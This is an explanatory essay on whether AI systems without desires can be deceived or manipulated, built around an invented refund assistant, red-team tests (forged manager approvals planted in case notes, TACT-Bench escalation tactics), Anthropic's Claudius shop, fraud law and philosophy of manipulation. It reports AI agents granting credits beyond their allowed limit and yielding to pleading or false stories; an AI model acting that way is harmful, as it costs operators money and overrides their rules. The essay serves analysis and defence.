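# How AI systems with no desires of their own can be manipulated, deceived and tricked

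## The puzzle and the background it needs

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer customers, read documents and handle payments, and people have found many ways to trick these systems. A trick, broadly, is any input someone makes to get a system to act against the purpose of its operator, the person or firm that deploys it. Successful tricks have produced unearned refunds, leaked data and broken rules. They are usually called "deception" and "manipulation", words that come from dealings among people, whose desires a con artist can exploit. Many hold that AI systems have no desires. If they are right, it is unclear what a con artist exploits in an AI system, or whether the words apply.

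### A refund assistant and four ways to trick it

Take an online shop that has put a language model in charge of refunds. (A language model is a program that developers have trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.) The shop's model reads customers' messages and photographs, looks up their orders, and can send money back through a payment tool. The shop has instructed it to refund damaged or missing goods up to a fixed sum, and to get a manager's approval for anything above that. A dishonest customer has at least four routes to money the shop does not owe:

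- sending an altered photograph in which an intact item looks torn;
- getting text in front of the model that reads like an order from a manager;
- pleading, or starting with a small request and climbing to a large one;
- telling a false story, say about a parcel already on its way back, with a forged receipt to support it.

The assistant is invented, but people have tried each of these tricks on real shops or on test versions of them. Digiday's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands battle a surge of AI-driven return fraud* describes a customer of the bedding firm Boll & Branch who sent in photographs of torn sheets. The tear did not look the way cotton frays, and one picture still carried an AI watermark. Staff asked to see the damage on a video call and never heard back, though the firm's chief executive thinks a few other fakes probably got through. The article also describes customers using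 AI to forge shipping receipts for returns they never posted and police reports about parcels that had supposedly gone missing. Fake photographs and receipts can fool people too, and the shops in these cases mostly relied on human staff, so the cases are evidence about the tricks more than about AI.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a closer match to the forged order. The platform, which is used to test attacks on AI systems, includes a customer-service assistant that runs on Google's Gemini 3 Pro model and may give at most $100 in store credit per incident. In one example, the testers tried to get $325. Their attack consisted entirely of invented managers' approvals, which they planted in the case notes and the order record before the conversation began. In its reply to the customer, the assistant cited the forged approval and said a manager had already reviewed the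 situation.

Pleading worked on Claudius, a Claude model that ran a small but real shop in the San Francisco office of its developer, Anthropic. Staff cajoled it over chat into handing out many discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a later phase in which Claudius believed a false story. During a vote on a name for the shop's new AI "chief executive", one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name. Claudius accepted the claim, then confused naming the executive with choosing one and announced that a human employee had won the post. The project's overseers had to step in.

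The tricks overlap in practice, since a forged approval is also a false story and a plea usually comes with one. They differ in which part of the input influences the system: how it looks, what rank its author seems to have, how hard the customer presses, or which facts the customer alleges.

### How the assistant works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare each prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if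 it gave 1%. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the penalty slightly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples.

The resulting base model continues text. Given a customer's complaint, it might well continue with a second complaint. Developers therefore train it further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the latter, people compare pairs of answers, the developers fit a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights towards answers that score well. Helpful and agreeable answers tend to score well.

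Once trained, the refund assistant receives each case as one long sequence that starts with the shop's rules, followed by the customer's messages, the order records and any notes on file. Software converts photographs into numbers that the model can process alongside the text. Markers show where one part ends and the next begins, and training teaches the model to give the shop's rules more weight than a customer's remarks. But both are part of the same input, and nothing in how the model works guarantees that it will rank them correctly. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which gets a model to obey text it should have treated as information or as a low-priority request. The input is also all the information the model has about the case. The staff at Boll & Branch could ask for a video call, but the refund assistant can check a customer's story against anything outside that input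 only if the shop has given it a way to do so.

A language model that can act through tools is an agent. The model itself only produces text, but some of that text is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies details such as an order number and an amount. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A single refund may take several rounds, in which the model looks up the order, checks the delivery date, issues the payment and writes to the customer. The damage a trick can do therefore depends heavily on which tools the operator has connected. In the second phase of its shop experiment, for example, Anthropic let Claudius browse suppliers' websites but withheld any payment interface, so that a human had to check each purchase.

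A decision model, by contrast, is a program trained to turn an input into a score, a label or a move, and it does nothing else. One example is a program that takes a position in the board game Go and returns a move. Another is a fraud filter. Mastercard offers retailers a tool that searches transaction data for anomalies and flags suspicious returns, such as dozens of returns on one card number across many sellers. The retailer can then withhold the refund.

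A filter of this kind computes a score *s* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is a list of numbers describing the transaction, and the shop pays automatically whenever *s* is below some threshold *t*. A plea or an order from a supposed manager can't affect the score, because *x* has no place for either. But anyone who can alter the numbers in *x* may be able to push *s* below *t*. Altered inputs can therefore work against both decision models and language models, while the other three tricks require a system that takes in language.

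### Desires, goals and dispositions

Whether any of these systems wants anything depends partly on what counts as wanting, and three different things can pass under that name.

A system has an *inherent desire* when it wants something for its own sake, rather than because of a task or an instruction. A hungry person, for example, wants food without being told to. An *assigned goal* is an aim that a system receives from its operator, its instructions or its training objective. The refund assistant's aim of settling complaints within the shop's rules is an assigned goal, because the same model would have translated the complaints into French if the shop had asked for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes agents as designed to pursue goals "which are often specified by users in natural language".

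A *mere disposition to respond* is less than either. A vending machine drops a can when a coin falls through the slot, or a worthless slug of the same size and weight. It has no aim in doing so, and if the can jams, it does not try another way to deliver it. An agent that finds the payment tool out of order, by contrast, might offer store credit instead. This flexibility about means is a large part of why people speak of agents as having goals.

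Real behaviour does not fit neatly under these headings, as the office shop shows. In the second phase, Anthropic put another AI agent in charge of Claudius as chief executive, partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts, and gave it a tool for setting targets, such as making no sale at a loss. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Yet the executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic suspects that the models' "training to be helpful" caused many of the problems.

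Here a tendency persisted despite a conflicting assigned goal. It could be a bare disposition, or a second assigned goal that came from training and competed with the one in the instructions. Some might even call it a want. Better instructions eventually curbed the unwise discounts, which is slight evidence against a deep-seated want, though people also restrain their wants when instructed to. Knowing that the tendency came from training doesn't help much to settle the question, because people got most of their desires from evolution and upbringing, and few would conclude that those desires belong to someone else.

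### The argument that nobody can deceive such a system

The puzzle can be put as an argument in three steps:

1. To manipulate or deceive something is to work on what it wants.
2. AI systems such as the refund assistant want nothing.
3. So nobody can manipulate or deceive them.

The argument is somewhat plausible. Swindlers commonly exploit greed, fear or loneliness, and it is hard to see how they could swindle creatures with none of these. A device can also be made to do something without being deceived, as when someone picks a lock.

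But a human clerk in the same shop might not care whether the shop gains or loses money, and might approve refunds only because that is the job. A forged receipt would still deceive this clerk. It would give the clerk a false belief and rely only on an aim that the employer assigned. The clerk presumably wants to be paid, but the forger does not exploit that want. So the claim that all deception works on the target's wants looks doubtful, at least if "wants" means inherent desires. Manipulation is a harder case, because flattery and guilt do seem to depend on something in the target, and philosophers disagree about whether that something must be a desire.

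People often cite how developers build AI systems as evidence that the systems want nothing, but this evidence is weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Training that rewards certain outcomes could in principle produce something that functions like a preference for them, and experiments are needed to determine whether it has.

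Even someone who finds both premises attractive faces a further problem, because the argument needs a single meaning of "wants" on which both are true. If "wants" includes assigned goals, the first premise is easier to accept, but the second is false, because the shop has given its assistant a goal. If "wants" covers only inherent desires, the second premise is safer, but the clerk is an apparent counterexample to the first.

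The conclusion fits poorly with what happens when somebody tries to manipulate such a system. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated retailer with a database, 33 tools and a written policy, and had six language models serve in turn as its assistant. Another model played the customers. For each attack, it had a persona, a story and a set of escalating tactics, such as urgency, claims of authority or an alleged approval by an earlier agent, and it adapted its messages to the assistant's replies. Only the assistant could see the policy, which expressly prohibited whatever the customer was trying to get. In one scenario, the customer tried to have a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval.

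On the basic attacks, the assistants failed between 28% of the time (Claude Opus 4.8) and 48% (Mistral Large 3). These figures overstate how often the customer succeeded, because an assistant also "failed" if it resisted the forbidden request and then did not complete a permitted one. Comparing attacks with and without prescribed tactics is more informative. Under the same scoring, the six models failed about 20% of the time on average when the simulated customer had the same objective and facts but no prescribed tactics, and about 39% of the time when it used the story and the ladder.

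The average rose again, to 56%, when the customer first completed an honest, unrelated task in the same conversation. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested whether this was because the policy was by then too far back in the model's input. They sent the whole policy again to two of the models just before the attack, and the failure rate did not fall.

A defender of the argument can accept all of these numbers and still deny that anyone deceived the assistants. On this view, the assistants malfunctioned, as a lock does when it is picked, and "trick" is a figure of speech. The word is common in security writing. Stanford HAI's *What is Prompt Injection?*, a glossary entry from the university's AI institute, defines the attack as the use of malicious input to "trick" a language model. But this usage doesn't prove anything about what goes on inside the model.

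The comparison with the lock is imperfect, because a pick works by its shape, while the forged approval in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* appears to have worked by its meaning. The assistant repeated the approval's content to the customer as a reason. This evidence is only suggestive, since a language model can give a plausible reason for an output that had some other cause. Even if the approval's meaning did drive the assistant's behaviour, it remains open whether responding to meaning, in pursuit of a goal that somebody else assigned, is enough to make a system a target of deception.

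## What a system needs in order to be deceived

On the usual definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something false. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, specifies that the deceiver aims to produce a particular belief in the other party and thinks this belief would be false. Some philosophers dispute this traditional account.

Most writing on AI and deception, including Tarsney's, is about AI systems that mislead people. Intention is a difficult part of those cases because philosophers disagree about whether a language model intends anything. When a person tricks a model, the intention is the person's. Under the definition, the model only has to come to hold a false belief.

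The definition of deception doesn't mention desire, so the indifferent shop clerk counts as deceived as soon as they take the forged receipt for a real one. Whether an AI system can be deceived then depends on whether it can believe things.

Beliefs may be easier to attribute to a language model than desires. Tarsney notes that it is hard to work out what a model "really believes", but he thinks researchers are making substantial progress on methods for finding out. Attributing desires, preferences or intentions looks "significantly harder" to him.

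A true statement can cause the false belief. Tarsney's example is a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will. Conduct can also cause it. In the English case *DPP v Ray*, a man ate a restaurant meal, decided not to pay, and sat at his table until the waiter went into the kitchen. The House of Lords held, by a bare majority, that by staying seated he had given the false impression that he meant to pay. Ignorance alone does not amount to being deceived. An employer who hears nothing of a manager's secret sideline and never considers the matter has not been deceived, because the employer has no false belief about it.

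### How English law handled machines

For almost forty years, English courts had a practical reason to ask whether anyone can deceive a machine. In 1903, in *Re London and Globe Finance Corporation*, Mr Justice Buckley defined deceiving as inducing "a man to believe" that a false thing is true. The Theft Act 1968 then made deception an element of several offences, replacing the older "false pretence". The committee that proposed the change preferred "deception" because it drew attention to the effect "on the mind of the person deceived", according to *Fraud* (2002), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales. Prosecutors therefore had to show that the defendant had put a false belief into the victim's mind, and that this belief was at least one of the reasons the victim handed something over.

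Lawyers cite *Davies v Flackett* (1973) for the view that nobody can deceive a machine, since it has no mind. A short summary of the case adds that this may not hold for the purposes of the Theft Acts. The Law Commission had no such doubt. In its view, machines lack minds and therefore beliefs, so nobody can deceive them. It did not argue for the premise that machines have no minds, probably because its examples were things like vending machines and automated booking systems.

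This meant that someone who got a service by feeding false information to a machine might have committed no offence, although someone who got property that way was normally guilty of theft. The Law Commission's examples include a traveller who gives false card details to an automated booking system and receives a ticket. The traveller has not deceived the booking system, because it is not a person, or the staff who check tickets, because they care only whether each passenger has one.

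The requirement of a false belief was also hard to apply to people. When a customer pays by card, the issuer guarantees the payment, so the merchant has little reason to wonder whether the customer has authority to use the card. It was therefore unclear whether a customer with a stolen card had deceived a merchant who never thought about it. In *Charles* and *Lambie*, the House of Lords held that such a customer obtains the goods by deception, provided the merchant would have refused the card on learning the truth. The Law Commission reported that many thought this reasoning artificial. The defendant would also have to be acquitted if the shop assistant admitted at trial that they would have taken the card anyway.

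The Lords had in effect asked what the merchant would have done instead of what the merchant had thought. Something without a mind can pass or fail that test, and Parliament had already written a similar one for machines. Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, inducing somebody to accept a false document as genuine includes inducing a machine to respond to it "as if it were a genuine instrument".

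In a 2000 discussion paper, the Law Commission raised the idea of stretching "deception" in the same way. The responses persuaded it that this was too artificial and would create difficulties in ordinary cases with human victims. It instead recommended a separate offence of obtaining services dishonestly, which would not require deception, reasoning that the real wrong was taking a valuable benefit without paying. If a non-subscriber downloads paid information from a website, the Commission argued, it hardly matters whether they typed in a subscriber's password or found a way around the password screen.

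Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, in force since January 2007, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss, even if no gain or loss happens. According to the *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, it also does not matter whether a merchant who accepts a misused card is deceived. Section 2(5) extends the offence to false statements that someone submits to a machine or software built to handle messages, even if no human sees them. The example in the notes is typing a number into a chip-and-PIN machine.

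Under these rules, a customer who dishonestly sends a forged receipt to the refund assistant to get money commits fraud even if the assistant rejects the claim. A court can convict without deciding whether the assistant believed anything, because the offence now depends on what the customer does. The drafters succeeded in their aim of making it irrelevant whether machines can be deceived, so the Act should not be read as Parliament's decision that they can be.

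### Automated trading in American courts

Wire fraud, the American offence of fraud by electronic communication, still depends partly on the recipient because it requires a material misrepresentation, roughly a falsehood that could affect the recipient's decision. Two prosecutions over cryptocurrency trading have raised the question of what this requirement means when the recipient is software.

Mango Markets was a platform whose software lent cryptocurrency against collateral. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of the platform's own token, then borrowed about $110 million against his inflated position. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but that Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other convictions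 in 2025. The judge reasoned that Eisenberg had told the platform nothing false, because it had "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral". He also found that Eisenberg had not promised to repay by using a function called "borrow", because the platform had no terms of service that gave the word that meaning.

As the law firm WeirFoulds reads the ruling, Eisenberg could not have influenced the lending contract with false representations because the contract executed itself. The passages that DL News quotes suggest a narrower finding, that he made no false representation. Prosecutors appealed. In a brief filed that December, they pointed to a user guide that required borrowers to pay interest, and argued that the platform's algorithm did not differ meaningfully from the programs banks use to approve loans. No decision on the appeal appears to have been published.

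The second case ended on November 16, 2026, when Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains the mechanism. (MEV, or "maximal extractable value", is the profit available from choosing the order of transactions.) On the Ethereum network, traders run "sandwich bots", programs that make money by placing trades just before and after someone else's. In April 2023 the brothers placed eight transactions as bait. Once the bots had bundled trades around them, the brothers needed to see inside the bundle before it was final. They sent the relay, the software that held the bundle, a signed summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay released the contents without checking those fields. The brothers then swapped in their own transactions and, according to prosecutors, took about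 $25 million in about 12 seconds.

A jury had deadlocked on the case in November 2025, and there will be no retrial. Judge Clarke found that the falsified fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", and so could not be a material misrepresentation. She also described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she compared the case with Eisenberg's and left open whether the brothers' conduct was moral and whether it broke some other law.

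According to these accounts, neither judge relied on the premise that software has no mind. Judge Clarke's main reason would apply equally to a human clerk who never looked at the box on the form that contained the lie. Automation doesn't always protect defendants. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a man of fraud and money laundering over funds taken from a cryptocurrency exchange. He had argued that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code.

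### Belief judged by behaviour

The courts repeatedly considered what the recipient would have done if given the truth. Some computer scientists define belief in a similar way. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues propose that a system believes a statement *p* if it acts as it would have acted had it observed that *p* was true. They also require that the system respond to *p* at all.

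In simplified notation, let *a* be what the system actually does. Let *a*(*p*) be what it would do on observing that *p* is true, and *a*(not-*p*) what it would do on observing that *p* is false. The system believes *p* when

*a* = *a*(*p*), and *a*(*p*) ≠ *a*(not-*p*).

Suppose *p* is "a manager approved this $325 credit", and the refund assistant would pay if it saw a real approval and refuse if it learned there was none. Under the definition, if it pays after reading a forged approval, it believes *p*. If it instead writes to the manager to check, it neither pays nor refuses, so it believes neither *p* nor its opposite.

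The second condition explains the Peraire-Bueno ruling rather well. The relay would have released the bundle whatever was in the two fields, so it had no belief about them and could not have been deceived about them. The definition also matches the House of Lords' decision about the merchant who would have refused the stolen card, and the acquittal in the case where the shop assistant would have taken it regardless. This agreement is only mild support for the definition, because the judges were deciding whether a falsehood had made a difference and had no theory of belief in mind.

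The sandwich bots are more plausible victims of deception than the relay. Prosecutors showed the jury an example in which a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25 before the brothers interrupted the sequence of trades. The bot presumably would not have paid if it had observed that they were about to interrupt it. By the definition, then, it believed that the trades would go through. This is compatible with the acquittal, because fraud requires a misrepresentation as well as a mistaken victim, and the judge found no misrepresentation that mattered.

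The definition can go wrong when applied to a single action. If the refund assistant ignores the forged approval and pays because the customer has pleaded for an hour, it is still doing what it would have done on seeing a real approval. By the definition, it therefore has a belief that in fact played no part in the payment.

A natural fix is to look at more of the system's behaviour. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having, to a sufficient degree, the whole cluster of dispositions people associate with believing it. Someone who believes the shop is shut will tell you so if you ask, won't walk there to buy milk, and will infer that the manager has gone home. An assistant that paid only because of the pleading would probably fail a test like this, because it wouldn't tend to mention the approval or rely on it elsewhere.

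Schwitzgebel's cluster also includes dispositions to feel things, such as surprise on finding the door open. If a machine feels nothing, it can match only part of the cluster. *Functional belief* refers to the remaining part, an internal state that makes a system act as if something were true, whether or not it feels anything. An advantage of such a theory is that it makes the question partly empirical. As Tarsney points out, once somebody has said which functional state counts as a given belief, researchers can investigate whether a system has it. They can't settle by experiment whether the theory was the right one to choose.

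### A thermostat, a chess program and the refund assistant

If someone holds a lit match under a thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 15°C, the heating goes off. The thermostat would also have switched the heating off if it had accurate information that the room had reached 20°C, and would have left it on if it had accurate information that the room had not. So by the formula, it believes that the room has reached 20°C. This belief is false, and the person with the match caused it intentionally, so the case meets the definition of deception. Most people would take this as a sign that something is wrong with the definition.

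Even if we accept that the thermostat has a very thin kind of belief, it is unclear what that belief is about. The device has one sensor and one switch. Its state tracks the temperature of the sensor at least as well as that of the room, and the sensor really is hot. Nothing in how the thermostat works favours "the room is warm" over "the sensor is warm", and if its state means the latter, it has made no mistake. Mango Markets' software raises the same difficulty. Its figure for Eisenberg's collateral was correct if it stood for the current market price, but badly wrong if it stood for what the lenders could recover.

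A chess program is harder to dismiss as something that can be deceived. It keeps a record of where every piece stands, works out what would follow from many possible moves, and compares the results. These representations are linked, so moving one pawn can change its assessment of a dozen lines of play. Suppose an opponent offers a knight as bait, and the punishment for taking it lies just beyond the point where the program stops looking ahead. The program takes the knight as if the capture were safe, but would have played another move if its search had found the punishment. The capture was a blunder in that position, so no sensor reading could make the program right after all.

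It is still arguable whether the opponent *deceived* the program, since the whole position was visible and one could say the program just miscalculated. A clearer case is an operator who enters the wrong position on purpose. The program may be able to reject an impossible board, such as one with two white kings. But it can't check a legal position against the real board, because the operator's entry is its only information about where the pieces are.

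The refund assistant can have several sources of information about the same claim. Suppose a customer says that a parcel is on its way back and supplies a forged drop-off receipt. If the shop has given it access, the assistant can also check the courier's tracking record, the warehouse log and the date of the order. A genuine courier scan could replace the receipt and lead to the same refund. A warehouse note that the tracking number belongs to a different parcel ought to stop the refund, even though the receipt is unchanged. This is a good reason to describe the assistant's state as being about the parcel, and there is no similar reason to describe the thermostat's state as being about the room.

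The claim also affects more than the refund. An assistant that accepts the story may mark the order as returned, tell the customer when to expect the money, and reject a second claim for the same item. The mistake about the parcel then affects all of these actions, and a later discovery can correct it in all of them. The assistant is still vulnerable because it can compare only the information it receives, which is largely why false stories work on agents.

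Language models fit this description imperfectly. The test assistant that issued store credit on a forged approval also repeated the approval to the customer, so the approval affected more than one part of its output. Claudius, the model that ran Anthropic's office shop, accepted a false claim about a vote and drew further conclusions from it, but it confused naming the new executive with choosing one. A person with a clear belief about the vote would be unlikely to do that. Inner structure matters as well as behaviour, and the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein examine both when they ask whether models have minds. For now, language models seem to have patchy functional beliefs, which are more coherent in some situations than in others.

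### Is it only wrong input?

A sceptic may reply that talking about belief is unnecessary. If you type 71 into a calculator when you meant 17, it will give the right answer to the wrong sum, and nobody would say you had deceived it. On this view, the refund assistant is a very large calculator that computed a refund from the customer's false input.

A forged receipt is wrong input to a human clerk as well as to an AI assistant, so a sceptic who says that only the clerk is deceived has to say what the clerk has that the assistant lacks. One answer is that the clerk can compare the receipt with other evidence and draw conclusions from it. The assistant can do some of this too, so the difference would be one of degree. The other answer is that the clerk is conscious, or understands the receipt in some way that no machine does. That is a serious position, but it is a theory of belief and needs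 its own defence, because it isn't part of the definition of deception. The Law Commission did not have to choose between these answers when it wrote that a machine "has no mind", because a vending machine can't be deceived on either of them.

Describing a deceived assistant as having a functional belief also leads to predictions that experiments could check. If the assistant has a functional belief that a forged approval is real, rewording the approval without changing its meaning should make little difference, adding a record that contradicts it should often make the assistant hesitate, and the assistant's answer to a question about what follows from the approval should fit the false claim. Describing the approval only as "wrong input" doesn't help predict what the assistant will do, because that description is compatible with any of these results and with their opposites.

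Tarsney's definition of deception suggests another check. He counts a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to deliberate. He wrote the definition for human audiences, but a tester could adapt it by giving the same model the same case and adding that no manager had approved anything. If the model then refuses to pay, the forgery had led it to act differently than it would have if fully informed.

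Some tricks would fail these tests, and the sceptic is right about those. If a meaningless string of characters gets a model to make a payment, and a small change to the string stops it from working, there was no false claim for the model to believe. The same is probably true when a thief adjusts a transaction's details until a fraud filter's score falls below the threshold, which is much more like holding a match under a thermostat than lying to a clerk.

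## Whether manipulation needs a target that wants something

People usually call flattery, nagging and guilt trips manipulation, though all three can work without false statements and so need not involve deception. Philosophers tend to place manipulation somewhere between giving people good reasons and forcing them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) shows that they disagree about its exact definition. Their definitions require different things of the target, and only some require it to have desires.

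Three cases help to compare the definitions. In the first, somebody holds a lit match under a thermostat, and the heating goes off. In the second, a customer asks a human clerk for a refund that the shop's rules forbid. She says repeatedly, and truthfully, that her daughter's birthday will be spoiled, and implies that this will be the clerk's fault. The clerk feels guilty and pays. In the third, she sends the same messages to the refund assistant, and it pays.

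### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. One method is lying. For example, someone could get their partner to clean the house by falsely saying that the partner's mother-in-law is about to visit. Manipulators can also play on desires and emotions, or exploit mental shortcuts such as the tendency to follow a crowd. The definition therefore doesn't require a manipulator to use the target's desires.

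The definition does seem to require awareness. The thermostat is unaware of everything, so it would be odd to say that someone had hidden the match from it. Susser and colleagues care about covertness because people who know that someone is trying to influence them can allow for it when they decide. This suggests that an influence is hidden only from a target that could have taken it into account. A tester could check whether the refund assistant can take an influence into account by adding a note to its input saying that the customer is trying to exploit guilt, and seeing whether it then refuses to pay. But the definition refers to conscious awareness, so a strict reader could still exclude any system that isn't conscious.

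The account also has trouble with guilt trips on people. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes a father who gets his daughter to cancel a holiday in Brazil by telling her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. Barnhill counts this as manipulation even if the daughter knows exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at covert influence, and hold that, strictly speaking, the manipulator has not succeeded. That is hard to accept here, because the father got what he wanted.

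Other philosophers suggest that only the manipulator's intentions have to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and makes no secret of wanting one.

### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Acting manipulatively means trying to make someone fall short of any of these ideals.

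Giving the target a false belief is enough to manipulate it. In Noggle's first example, a swindler poses as a police officer and persuades a woman to withdraw her life savings, supposedly to help catch a dishonest bank teller. Someone could manipulate the refund assistant in the same way with a forged receipt, if a functional belief counts as a belief.

A belief alone doesn't usually lead to action, so the woman at the bank must also have some motive, perhaps a wish to help the police. Trickery may therefore need a target with some aim, but an assigned goal works as well as an inherent desire.

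The guilt trip is a harder case because it appears to work through emotion. Noggle's discussion of sulking suggests how it could work without any. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows what he prefers, so he is trying to make her give his preference more weight than it deserves. Noggle draws on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions influence what people pay attention to. If guilt works partly by making people give certain facts too much weight, a system could make the same error without feeling guilty. The refund assistant would only have to give the daughter's birthday more weight than the shop's rules allow. This is at most part of how guilt affects people, who will also give things up to escape the unpleasant feeling.

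Noggle defines manipulative action by the manipulator's intention, just as lying depends on what the liar believes. Someone can therefore act manipulatively towards a thing that cannot be manipulated. For example, a man who believed his thermostat could feel undeserved shame, and tried to make it do so, would be acting manipulatively. The customer actually *manipulated* the assistant only if the attempt succeeded, which requires the assistant to have states that can fall short of the ideals.

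Barnhill largely accepts Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. In two of her invented cases, an adviser gets a president to approve the same harsh policies. She counts it as manipulation when the adviser flatters the president's image of himself as a tough man, but not when the adviser tells him that looking tough will help him win re-election. Appealing to people's self-interest can lead them to act badly without being manipulative, so Barnhill adds the condition that the target must fall short of Noggle's ideals in a way that is typically against their self-interest, or likely to be so in the circumstances.

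If a language model has no interests, nobody can manipulate it in Barnhill's sense, however badly a trick distorts its reasoning. A human clerk who gives away the shop's money out of misplaced guilt may also lose nothing personally, but Barnhill can answer that giving in to misplaced guilt is *typically* against people's interests. To give the same answer about the assistant, she would have to show that giving in is typically against language models' interests.

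In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk doubts the self-interest condition for a different reason. He imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. Klenk considers this manipulation even though the voters reasoned well and the result may suit them. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they choose a method that works without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the target. This condition mainly concerns the manipulator, and the customer with the birthday story probably meets it whether she is writing to a clerk or a machine. But many people will doubt that the politician manipulated anyone, since the voters got sound arguments.

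### Pressure

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are hard for trickery accounts to explain because the target may end up with no false belief or inappropriate feeling. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as a kind of pressure, in which refusing has unpleasant consequences that aren't severe enough to count as coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver similarly describe manipulators as putting pressure on the manipulable features of a person's "motivational system".

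The puzzle's first premise, that to manipulate something is to work on what it wants, is persuasive when manipulation works through pressure. The doctor's displeasure puts pressure on the patient because the patient minds it. Nobody can pressure a thermostat this way, because it doesn't mind anything.

Whether a customer can pressure the refund assistant depends on what she threatens. If the shop has told the assistant to keep customers satisfied and she threatens to post a bad review, refusing her conflicts with one of its assigned goals. The same threat could put pressure on an indifferent clerk who had orders to avoid complaints. Neither case involves an inherent desire, but the assistant does need a goal that the threat can affect.

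Suppose the customer says instead that she will think less of the assistant. The shop has not told it to care what she thinks of it. If it gives in, training may have left it with something that works like a wish to be liked. Or it may have learned from human writing that people often yield to such remarks, and be continuing the conversation accordingly. Giving in doesn't show which explanation is right. If it is the second, the customer used the words of a guilt trip and got the usual result, even though the assistant had no wish to be liked that she could exploit.

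In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to bring pressure and trickery under one definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. In trickery the mistake is a faulty mental state, and in pressure it is *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement. An assistant that correctly stated that a claim broke the rules and then paid it would look akratic. But in people, akrasia usually involves a desire that overpowers their judgement, whereas the assistant might just have produced two inconsistent outputs. Pressure also may not always work through akrasia, since the patient might sensibly judge that good relations with the doctor are worth taking a pill.

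An appeal to pressure can't support the first premise in any case, because the premise is about all manipulation, and most of the philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that *some* manipulation takes this form.

### Weaknesses and reasons

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined attempted manipulation as trying to influence someone's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he included playing on a weakness to cover pressure, which he thought manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will stop the target from resisting.

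A weakness doesn't have to be a desire. Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, looks like a weakness whatever causes it. But if any exploitable flaw counts, the thermostat has a weakness too, because it responds to heat at its sensor as though the whole room were warm. Barnhill defines a weakness more narrowly, as a trait that makes someone likely to fall short of ideals in a way that is typically against their self-interest. This definition excludes the thermostat, but it again raises the question of whether a language model has interests.

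In Rudinow's best-known example, a man pretends to be suicidal to get a place on a psychiatric ward. A police officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist does not believe him, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has manipulated them both by changing the officer's beliefs and the psychiatrist's options.

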